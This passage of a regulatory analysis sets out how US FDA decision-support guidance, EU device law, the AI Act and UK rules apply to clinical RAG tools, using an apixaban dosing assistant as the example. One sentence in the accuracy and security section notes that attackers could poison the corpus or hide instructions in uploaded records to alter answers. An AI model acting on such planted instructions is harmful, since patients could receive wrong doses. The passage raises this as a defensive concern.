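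The 2026 guidance keeps the FDA's reading of the statute but changes how the agency enforces it. If software recommends a single option because only one is clinically appropriate, and it meets every other criterion, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce device requirements. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that suggests a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

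Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than the statutory exclusion. A product under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, whereas non-device CDS is outside the definition of a device, and the FDA cannot change that by rewriting its guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe that the outcome is the same for developers for now, but that the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need. Danzis and Dworkin advise companies to consider whether the policy will survive a change of administration, and a hospital that plans to keep a tool in its record system for ten years should do the same.

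Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. The maker of an antibiotic program can work this out in advance for a limited set of infections, but a RAG tool answers whatever the doctor types. A question about the dose of apixaban usually has one right answer, but a question about which anticoagulant to use may have several, and a tool that names only one of them falls outside the policy. To stay within it, the tool would need to detect when reasonable alternatives exist and list them.

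### Time and information to check the answer

Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to review that basis. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently.

The FDA does not define "time-critical", but its examples narrow down the meaning. The FDA may exercise enforcement discretion for software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A tool that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into care pathways is acceptable, while one for acute back pain after an injury is not. Predicting hospital admission for heart failure from a wearable's daily readings also counts as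 time-critical. That seems strict, since a doctor would often have hours to consider the prediction.

For software that leaves enough time, the FDA recommends giving the professional the following information, in the product or its labelling:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be;
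- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies;
- with each output, the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected.

These are recommendations, so a company may meet the criterion in another way. Gonzalez and Newberger found the 2022 version's recommendations "virtually impossible to meet". They welcome the newer version, which accepts a summary of the general approach and warns against information overload.

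A RAG company can easily describe its search method and corpus, but the foundation model is harder to describe because its supplier may not disclose the training data. *FDA loosens the reins*, by the law firm McDermott, tells developers who rely on language models to consider whether the training data are accessible enough for independent review. Validation is difficult too. The FDA wants doctors to see study results so they can judge how the software would perform on their own patients, but a study of an open-ended tool can cover only a small fraction of the questions doctors will ask.

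Two of the FDA's examples are close to RAG. In both, software uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies and returns a ranked list of drugs. The FDA classes the tool for cancer as non-device CDS and the tool for depression as a device. The cancer tool identifies the full report of each study, summarises the study's strength, shows which studies best match the patient, and presents the warnings from the current drug label. The depression tool does not provide the full reports, the closest matches or the warnings, so its users cannot review the basis for the ranking.

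### Classifying the five versions

The FDA has not published a decision on any product quite like the apixaban tool. The classifications below are based on the agency's criteria and examples, and assume that the clinician versions give enough information for review.

| Version | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Non-device CDS | Gives professionals reference information from accepted sources |
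| Record | Non-device CDS, or a device under enforcement discretion | Recommends one dose for one patient, based on the label |
| ECG | Device | Analyses a waveform, so it fails Criterion 1 |
| Emergency | Device | Supports a time-critical decision, so it fails Criterion 4 |
| Patient | Device | Advises a patient instead of a professional, so it fails Criterion 3 |

The literature version is the simplest. The FDA's examples of non-device functions include providing relevant reference information about a disease. The company must intend the tool for health care professionals, a term the FDA reads to include nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists. Restricting accounts to licensed professionals would help show that intent.

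The record version resembles two FDA examples that are classified differently. In the first, software is non-device CDS if it gives professionals recommendations on using a prescription drug that are consistent with the current FDA-approved label, for a disease noted in the patient's record. The apixaban answer fits that description almost exactly. But "5 mg twice a day for this man" is also a specific treatment output, like the single antibiotic in the second example, which would make the tool a device under enforcement discretion. Neither classification currently requires FDA review.

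To keep either status, the record version should show how the patient's details fit the label's rule by listing his age, weight and creatinine and explaining that only the creatinine counts towards the lower dose. If the weight was recorded two years ago, the tool should show the doctor that date. It should also mention the label's warning about ketoconazole, because the FDA faulted the depression tool for leaving out label warnings. An answer based on the European label would not match the FDA's example, because the agency refers to labelling it has approved.

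Adding the ECG reader creates a device function, and enforcement discretion is unavailable because the software does not meet Criterion 1. The company could instead have a separate, cleared ECG product report atrial fibrillation in words, and use that report as an input to the dosing function. The FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information if the software uses them consistently with that device's labelling.

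The closest example to the emergency version is software for digoxin, a heart drug that can be toxic. The software uses symptoms, a prior diagnosis and a blood level to assess the risk of toxicity, and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk. It is a device because it gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision. A tool that advises a team on reversing apixaban in a bleeding patient does much the same.

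A doctor in an emergency department could also ask the literature version the reversal question. That use alone would not make it a device, but the company's argument that it is not a device would be much weaker if the company advertised it for emergencies.

### Do citations let a doctor review the basis?

The favourable classifications depend on Criterion 4, and the FDA has not said how a chatbot for clinicians could meet it. Its guidance mentions AI only as one possible method behind a recommendation, and none of its examples names a language model, so lawyers and researchers have had to work out the answer from the general wording.

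One can reasonably argue that citations are enough. The statutory test is whether the software's purpose is to enable a review, and it does not require every doctor to carry one out. The FDA wants the sources to be identified, available and understandable to the user. It also accepts a summary of the general method. A RAG tool can open the cited label at the relevant paragraph, which is more than many older decision-support programs offered. The doctor can then compare the rule with the patient's chart and reach her own conclusion.

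*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on liability for AI misdiagnosis, argues that generative models fail the requirement. On this view, the true basis of the output is a sequence of probabilities inside the model that nobody can inspect in a clinically useful way. The model's explanation of its reasoning is also generated text and may be wrong too. Citations do not solve the problem, because a real source may not support the claim, and a clinician would have to check every source to find out. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) takes a narrower view, but the law firm still tells developers to expect device oversight for opaque, "black-box" language models.

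The argument about hidden probabilities is too broad, because it would also apply to advice from a colleague. A doctor cannot inspect her colleague's brain, but she can check the advice against the drug label. For the apixaban dose, the basis that matters is the label's rule and three facts about the patient. If the tool shows all of these, she can redo the reasoning in less than a minute, and it makes little difference how the model produced its sentence.

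The objection that sources can mislead is much stronger, because physicians in the CORA experiment often followed a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. Checking also takes longer when an answer combines a dozen papers. Omissions are an even more serious problem, because the FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and a citation list does not show what the search missed.

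A bare list of links therefore should not satisfy Criterion 4, because, like the depression tool, it does not show how the evidence applies to the patient. Citations are more convincing when the tool quotes the decisive passage, matches it to the patient's details and flags what is missing. Even then, they work better for a narrow question about a label than for a broad one about managing a complex case, and most products accept both kinds of question.

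The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. Such a test could include wrong answers with plausible citations and measure how many the doctors catch. Passing it would be much better evidence that the design meets the criterion than showing that the tool lists its references.

### Chatbots and consumer health assistants

Under the guidance, software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". One example is software that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes, which fails Criterion 3 because the user is not a healthcare professional. By the same reasoning, the patient version of the apixaban tool is a device when it tells the man whether 5 mg is too much for his kidneys.

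In practice, the FDA has left general chatbots alone. According to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, Marty Makary, who announced the January guidance as FDA commissioner, said on television that the agency was "not going to outrun that lion", referring to tools such as ChatGPT and Google that only provide information. He added that the agency would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were still outside the FDA's purview.

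Makary's remark does not create a legal exemption or settle when information becomes a recommendation. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, contrasts ChatGPT Health's personalised answers with the older website WebMD, which showed every reader the same articles. A general page about apixaban is information, but an answer that applies the drug's dosing rule to a man's latest creatinine looks much more like a recommendation.

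OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after the first version of the new guidance appeared. In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the product is a device whatever OpenAI says about it. They write that people will predictably ask the chatbot about a lingering cough to avoid the cost of a doctor. In their view, the lack of safeguards against this is a design choice and therefore evidence of intent.

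Part of this argument is weak, because predictable use alone does not establish intent and a search engine also lacks safeguards against self-diagnosis. The connection to medical records is better evidence, because OpenAI built it to tailor health answers to the individual. Together with the FDA's statement about recommendations to patients, it supports a serious case that at least some of the product's functions are devices.

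Some consumer software can avoid FDA review. The Cures Act excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under a separate policy, the FDA does not enforce device requirements against certain symptom checkers. Covington reports that an earlier draft of the CDS guidance proposed similar treatment for some decision support for patients, but the FDA dropped this in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. Advice on an anticoagulant dose does not fit the lifestyle exclusion, because the drug treats a disease.

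Other companies have gone to the FDA. In March 2026, the agency gave RecovryAI's patient-facing generative application a breakthrough designation, which gives developers closer contact with the agency and faster review. The Congressional Research Service mentions it as an example of the FDA's work on generative devices. The FDA can thus treat similar software very differently depending on whether its maker presents it as medical. This gives companies an incentive to describe a health product as general information.

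### What companies say about their own status

OpenAI and the Duke team behind Scout both say their tools are not meant for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI could argue on that basis that its consumer health feature falls outside the basic definition of a device. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations. The company said it did not have to submit the feature to the FDA before release, according to MedTech Dive.

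A tool for professionals does not need to deny that it makes recommendations, because making them is part of Criterion 3. It would be more useful for the company to tell a hospital which exclusion or policy it relies on and how the product meets each criterion. A general disclaimer that the tool is "for informational purposes" does not provide that information.

Companies reach these conclusions themselves. The FDA publishes a list of more than 1,500 authorised devices that use AI, but a product missing from it may be non-device CDS, a device under enforcement discretion, or a device sold without the required authorisation.

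Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so companies were concentrating on administrative work and following established guidelines until the FDA clarified its expectations.

### The dispute over the guidance

Critics of the 2026 guidance disagree about whether the FDA now regulates too little or still claims too much power. Goodman and Morgan, who research clinical AI safety, worry that the guidance is too loose. They write that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories would probably have needed FDA sign-off under the earlier policy but could now reach clinics without it. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Bill Lotter, a researcher at Harvard Medical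 School and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, considers the new position a reversal for two uses of language models in radiology.

Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA law, share some of this concern. The FDA used to say that software giving a risk score for a specific disease failed Criterion 3, but it has deleted that statement and now lists several risk scores among the products it will not regulate. The two lawyers think the FDA has often been too conservative about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. They also call it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without first asking for public comment.

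The changes to the text are modest, but they matter more for RAG than that suggests. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, and Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Software that analyses images or supports urgent decisions remains a device, and software that gives a single recommendation must still meet the other three criteria. But a chat tool naturally gives one answer, so the earlier insistence on lists made ordinary conversation difficult. The main question for these tools is now whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, and the company decides that without the FDA checking first.

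Senator Bill Cassidy and many industry lawyers objected that the 2022 guidance added conditions Congress never wrote. The statute does not mention lists of options, time-critical decisions or "well-understood and accepted sources". Covington explains that the FDA had relied heavily on the plural word "recommendations" to deny the exemption to software that gives only one. The 2026 version did not withdraw that interpretation, so a company whose tool gives a single recommendation still depends on the FDA choosing not to enforce device requirements.

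The FDA's rule on urgent decisions follows fairly naturally from Criterion 4, because software can hardly enable an independent review if the user has no time for one. Its requirement for accepted sources also has some basis in the statute, which mentions peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines, though the words "such as" make these only examples of medical information. The agency's objection to single answers has the least support, because a doctor can review the basis for one recommendation as easily as for three, and often more easily.

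In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper does not specify which generative functions are devices. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded with *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which urged the agency not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition.

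## What do European Union device law and the AI Act require of it?

EU law has no exemption for decision support that a doctor can check. Software that recommends something for an individual patient is usually a medical device, even if it cites its sources well. An independent organisation normally has to assess it before sale. The record version of the apixaban tool can avoid FDA review in the United States but would need a certificate in Europe. The AI Act adds duties for the same product, but in July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them to August 2, 2028.

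### When software becomes a device

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 26, 2021, defines software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Lifestyle and well-being apps fall outside the definition.

The more practical distinctions come from MDCG 2019-11, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of national authorities and chaired by the Commission. The group published it in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it will have to justify doing so to its notified body, the independent organisation that checks higher-risk devices.

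The guidance excludes software that only stores, archives, transmits or simply searches data. Simple search means retrieving records by matching their metadata to search terms, as a library catalogue does. Software goes beyond simple search if it interprets what it finds, for instance to identify medical findings in a patient's record. Almost every RAG tool also goes beyond it, because it composes new text from the passages it retrieves. A tool that returned only a list of matching drug labels might still count as simple search.

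To count as a device, the software must also act for the benefit of individual patients. Decision support meets this condition if it combines medical databases with a patient's own data to produce recommendations, as does software that calculates a drug dose for a specific patient. Software that only supplies scientific literature or treatment pathways not directed at a particular patient does not. The group wrote these examples before RAG products existed, but they describe the record version well.

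In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice also issued a binding ruling on prescribing software, in a case brought by Philips France and Snitem, a French trade association. It held that a software function is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The case arose under the directive that preceded the MDR, but the MDR did not narrow the definition.

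None of these tests depends on whether the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation. Quoting the decisive passage of the label may reduce the risk from a wrong answer, but it does not exempt the product from device law.

The literature version is probably not a device if it explains the apixaban label in general terms. But a doctor can also type "78 years old, 70 kg, creatinine 2.2, what dose?" into it, and an answer of "2.5 mg twice a day" is a recommendation for one patient. The company could reduce its legal risk by designing the tool to give only the general rule, but this would make the tool less useful.

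### Rule 11 and the five versions

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. For most class I products, the manufacturer declares conformity itself. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must take part. Rule 11 sets the class for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment:

- class IIa is the starting point;
- class IIb applies if the decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention;
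- class III applies if the decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.

Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I. A tool that advises on treatment can rarely be in class I.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put every anticoagulant dosing tool in class III, since an overdose can cause a fatal bleed. MDCG 2019-11 is less strict and classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software's output determines the decision. Software that only informs care stays in class IIa even when the patient's condition is critical, while software that directly determines treatment in a critical situation is in class III.

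In the guidance's examples, software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa, an app that analyses a heartbeat to guide a physician's diagnosis is in class IIb, and software that analyses images for treatment decisions in acute stroke is in class III. The classifications below apply the rule and these examples to the apixaban tool.

| Version | Device in the EU? | Likely class |
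|---|---|---|
| Literature | Probably not, if it gives only general information | None |
| Record | Yes | IIa or IIb |
| ECG | Yes | IIb |
| Emergency | Yes | III, or IIb if it only supports the team's decision |
| Patient | Yes | IIb, though IIa is arguable |

The record version is the hardest to classify. It resembles the chemotherapy example because a doctor makes the decision, but it gives one dose instead of a ranked list. A notified body could reasonably conclude that the answer determines the treatment in practice, given how often physicians deferred to CORA's cited answers.

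Rule 11 does not distinguish between professionals and patients. The patient version is a device because it provides information for a treatment decision, and it arguably belongs in the higher class because there is no professional who might catch a mistake.

### Prof. Valmed

In 2025, the German company Validated Medical Information announced that its product Prof. Valmed had obtained certification under the MDR as a class IIb device. Reports described it as the first device based on a large language model to do so. Prof. Valmed is a RAG tool with a curated corpus, much like the literature version of the dosing tool. It is meant to help health professionals make decisions about diagnosis and treatment, and is not for patients to use on their own.

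By seeking certification, the company gained the right to advertise that its product helps with individual patients. It could have presented the product as a reference work and tried to stay outside device law, but a company that denies any medical purpose cannot safely advertise such help.

For class IIb devices, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation. The certificate is therefore better evidence than a company's own assurance. But it does not show how often Prof. Valmed's answers are wrong, and a hospital would have to ask the company, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III devices and implants. The certificate also does not show that patients do better when their doctors use the product, or that the product is better than an uncertified competitor.

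One certificate does not settle the class of similar products either. Another manufacturer might state a narrower purpose and argue for class IIa.

### When a hospital builds its own tool

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make a device for its own use without a notified body or a CE mark, the mark that declares conformity with EU law. A hospital in Berlin could use it to build something like Duke's Scout and add dosing recommendations. The device must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must:

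- keep the device within the same legal entity;
- make and use it under an appropriate quality management system;
- justify in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance;
- document the design, purpose and performance of the device, and publish a declaration that identifies it;
- review experience from clinical use and correct problems.

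The exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale, and member states may restrict it further.

The third condition gets harder to satisfy as more certified tools appear. Once a product such as Prof. Valmed is on the market, the hospital has to explain why that product cannot meet its patients' needs. A lower price does not qualify, because it is not a patient need. If patients need recommendations based on the hospital's records, a better reason might be that the certified product cannot read those records.

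A hospital can probably rely on the Article 5(5) exemption if it designs the index, the instructions and the checks itself, even if it buys the foundation model from another company. If it buys a finished assistant and changes only the logo, it has a weak claim to have made the device. If a hospital group's clinics are separate legal entities, one clinic cannot pass the tool to another under this exemption.

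### When a device is also a high-risk AI system

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs third-party assessment. The MDR is one of the listed laws, so AI software in class IIa, IIb or III is high-risk, while a class I product that needs no notified body is not. All four versions of the dosing tool that are devices would be high-risk.

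An in-house tool under Article 5(5) needs no notified body, so on this wording it is not high-risk. But the Act separately lists AI for emergency patient triage in Annex III, so a hospital-built tool that decides which patient the emergency department sees first could still be high-risk.

In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which represents member states under the AI Act, published joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6) on how the Act applies alongside device law. Device law determines whether the AI Act treats a product as high-risk, but that classification does not raise the product's device class. The manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation and extend its existing quality system to cover the AI Act. The notified body checks both sets of requirements in a single conformity assessment. The guidance is not binding, and the dates it gives are no longer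 current.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed those dates but kept the single assessment. Notified bodies for medical devices may assess the AI requirements if the authorities have already checked their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. They apply by type of technology, and generative AI has its own code, so even a notified body with long experience of infusion pumps will have to show that it can assess a language model.

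The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. A chat function that only helps a nurse find a page in an infusion pump's manual would not normally qualify, unless its failure would endanger someone. The narrower definition makes little difference to the record version, because that software is itself the device.

### What Articles 9 to 15 mean for retrieval

When applied to the dosing tool, the high-risk requirements cover most of the failures researchers have found in such tools, even though lawmakers wrote them as general rules without RAG in mind.

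**Risk management.** Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks throughout the product's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to test the system against metrics set in advance. For the record version, these risks include a chunk that contains only half the dosing rule, a patient weight that is two years old and a drug label from the wrong country. It is also foreseeable that a doctor will use the tool in an emergency, even if the instructions forbid it.

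Article 12 of the AI Act requires the system to log events automatically so that someone can trace how it behaved. A useful RAG log would contain the question, the corpus version, the retrieved passages, the model version and the answer. Without the passages, nobody could later tell whether a wrong dose came from a failed search or from the model misreading the right drug label. The logs will contain patient data, so privacy law also applies to them.

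Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions for users that describe the system's purpose, limits and accuracy, including how the provider measured accuracy. The Act does not specify whether the provider of a clinical RAG tool should count errors by sentence or by whole answer, although the choice can greatly change the score.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight: the system's design must let people understand its limits, interpret its output and disregard it. The article mentions automation bias by name. Effective oversight can take a product out of regulation in the United States, but in the EU it is one of several requirements for a product that stays regulated. A bare list of links would satisfy Article 14 as poorly as it satisfies the FDA's Criterion 4.

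**Accuracy and security.** Article 15 of the AI Act requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to resist outsiders who try to manipulate it. An attacker could change a RAG tool's answers without altering the model, by planting a false guideline in the corpus or hiding instructions in a document uploaded to a patient's record.

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already requires risk management, software verification and a clinical evaluation. The AI Act goes further than the MDR's text by requiring automatic logs and explicitly addressing automation bias.

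### Does the corpus fall under the data rules?

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and testing data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under the Act's definitions, these rules mostly do not apply to a collection of drug labels from which the tool writes its answers.

The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Adding the apixaban label to an index does not change these parameters. The label is closer to what the Act calls input data, which a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. No court has ruled on this, because the duties do not yet apply to devices.

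The same documents become training data if the company uses them to train the language model or the embedding model. The questions and patient cases it uses to test the finished tool are testing data either way, and they must reflect the geographical setting where the tool will operate. A company selling to German hospitals could not rely only on American exam questions. It should check, for example, that the tool recommends 2.5 mg for the 78-year-old man, as the European label requires.

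The AI Act is less clear about what a company must show for a foundation model it did not train. The European Parliament and Council reworded Article 10 in 2026 but kept two sets of data requirements. Systems that use techniques involving the training of AI models must meet the rules for training, validation and testing data, while other systems must meet them only for testing data. A RAG company may have trained nothing itself, but its product depends entirely on a trained model. If the first set applies, the company will need information about training data that its supplier may be reluctant to share.

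A poor corpus can still put a company in breach. An outdated drug label in the corpus is a foreseeable risk under Article 9 of the AI Act and reduces the accuracy that Article 15 requires, and a device that gives the wrong dose fails the MDR's own safety requirements. The company therefore has to maintain its corpus, but no article specifies how complete it must be or how quickly a revised label must be added.

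### Duties of foundation-model suppliers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include most foundation models. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, whether or not anyone uses the model in medicine. The supplier must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Suppliers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

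Open-source suppliers are exempt from some documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Suppliers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

These rules leave responsibility for the dosing tool with the RAG company, not the supplier. The company is the tool's provider and usually also its manufacturer under the MDR. Connecting a corpus to the foundation model does not by itself make the company the model's provider, since retrieval leaves the model unchanged.

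Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that trains an existing model further normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a large model further on a few million cardiology notes would use far less than that.

A company or hospital can take on the provider's duties for a high-risk *system* much more easily. Article 25 of the AI Act gives these duties to anyone who puts their own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that gives a general chatbot access to patient charts and sells it as a source of anticoagulant doses, for example, has changed the chatbot's purpose and must meet the high-risk requirements.

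The original provider must then cooperate. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council specified that this involves supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly prohibited changing its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI says its consumer health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which is not quite the same as prohibiting such a change. Companies that want to avoid the duty will presumably state the prohibition more clearly in their terms.

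The rule for components is stricter. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the companies that supply its AI models, tools or services, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to this list by name and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source. A small company that downloads such a model may have nobody to sign an agreement with.

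These Article 25 duties begin for medical devices in August 2028, with the rest of the high-risk rules. Until then, a RAG company has to negotiate for any information it needs beyond what the rules for general-purpose models guarantee.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus delays the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices by one year, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) started the Omnibus on November 19, 2025. The Parliament adopted the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council adopted it on June 29. It entered into force on July 27.

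| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| May 26, 2021 | MDR |
| February 2, 2025 | AI Act: banned practices, and measures to support staff's AI literacy |
| August 2, 2025 | AI Act: duties for suppliers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and marking generated text |
| December 2, 2026 | AI Act: marking generated text, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 |
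| December 2, 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for medical devices that need a notified body |

A European company selling the record version today must therefore comply with the MDR, but not yet with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. The transparency rules apply to the literature version too, although it is probably not a device. The Omnibus also relaxed the AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level.

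The main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The Commission had asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, but the standards organisations missed both that deadline and a later one. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timetable updated in October 2026, only one standard had appeared by then, on quality management. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. For these it points to a code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption.

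A high-risk system sold before August 2, 2028 comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

The exemption favours products that rarely change. A RAG company that replaces its foundation model every few months would probably lose the exemption with the first replacement after the deadline, although the Omnibus does not define a significant change in terms of model replacement. Routine additions to the corpus look less like a change of design.

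To remove overlaps, the Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027, which AI Act duties it will limit for products whose own legislation already gives equivalent or better protection. The overall level of protection may not fall, and the Parliament or the Council can veto the Commission's choice. Separate guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law are due on August 1, 2027. Manufacturers will thus learn which duties remain a year before they have to meet them.

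### The proposed revision of the MDR

A second reform, which the Commission proposed on December 16, 2025, could change all of this again. It would amend the AI Act's Annex I as well as the device regulations, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A of that annex to Section B. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act do not apply directly to products in Section B, so equivalent requirements have to come through the products' own legislation.

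The proposal is not law. In June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that governments had not yet agreed on a common position. Several supported a single framework for AI devices, but some wanted additional powers to write AI requirements into device law. Several were also cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications.

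The Parliament had aimed to vote on simplifying the device regulations in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that it would vote in December. Its public health committee has settled its position, according to the Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The Parliament and the Council must still agree on one text before anything changes for manufacturers.

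The revision would also relax the classification rules for certain devices, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. A software tool that moved from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body, and so would no longer be high-risk under the present AI Act.

### Should AI Act duties for devices go?

Manufacturers mostly object to having two sets of rules for one product. The trade association MedTech Europe does not openly argue for dropping the safeguards, and its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* warned that the Omnibus could "strip away AI-specific obligations under the banner of simplification". The association supported the Parliament's plan to keep requirements such as logging and human oversight and have specialised notified bodies check them within the MDR process. The governments wanted parallel requirements under both laws,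 and they got their way. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* therefore calls the MDR revision "the critical vehicle" for the association's remaining concerns. Speakers at an industry conference in Barcelona also asked for a more streamlined framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, is among those warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so it is not neutral, and it does not represent patients. The concern is still fair for generative tools, because their errors are hard for a doctor to notice.

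In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) instead argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they have only given Brussels more time. A postponement does leave manufacturers with the same duties when it ends.

The complaint about duplication is strongest for risk management, quality systems and documentation, where the two laws require much the same work. But the joint guidance already allows one file and one assessment, and the Commission can now remove duties that overlap. The industry would make a more convincing case if it identified which requirements still make companies do the same work twice.

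Moving devices to Section B would remove more than duplicate requirements. Article 25 would no longer apply directly, so the RAG company would lose its statutory right to a written agreement with the foundation-model supplier. It would still receive the general information that all model suppliers owe, but might not get the access it needs to test the model for a medical use. The specific rules on logs and automation bias would also stop applying unless they were added to device law.

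The Omnibus set a precedent when it moved machinery to Section B but ordered the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. If medical devices were moved with the same obligation, manufacturers could get their single framework without much loss of protection for patients. Without that obligation, patients would depend on the MDR's general requirements and on how well each notified body understands language models.

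## How do the United Kingdom and other countries regulate the same tools?

The United Kingdom left the EU before the MDR took effect, and Great Britain still regulates devices under rules based on the older EU directives. The record version of the apixaban tool is probably a device there too, but in the lowest risk class, so its maker can sell it without an outside check. Northern Ireland applies the MDR, so a hospital in Belfast could buy the same product only if a notified body had certified it. Australia, Canada, South Korea and China each have a different test.

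### When the MHRA treats a language model as a device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so device law is the main source of binding rules for a medical AI product. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) treats a general-purpose model as unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claim for it, but likely to be one if someone develops, adapts or directs it towards medical purposes. Connecting a model to a corpus of drug labels so that it can advise on doses looks like such an adaptation, while a general chatbot that answers the same dosing questions may fall outside device regulation.

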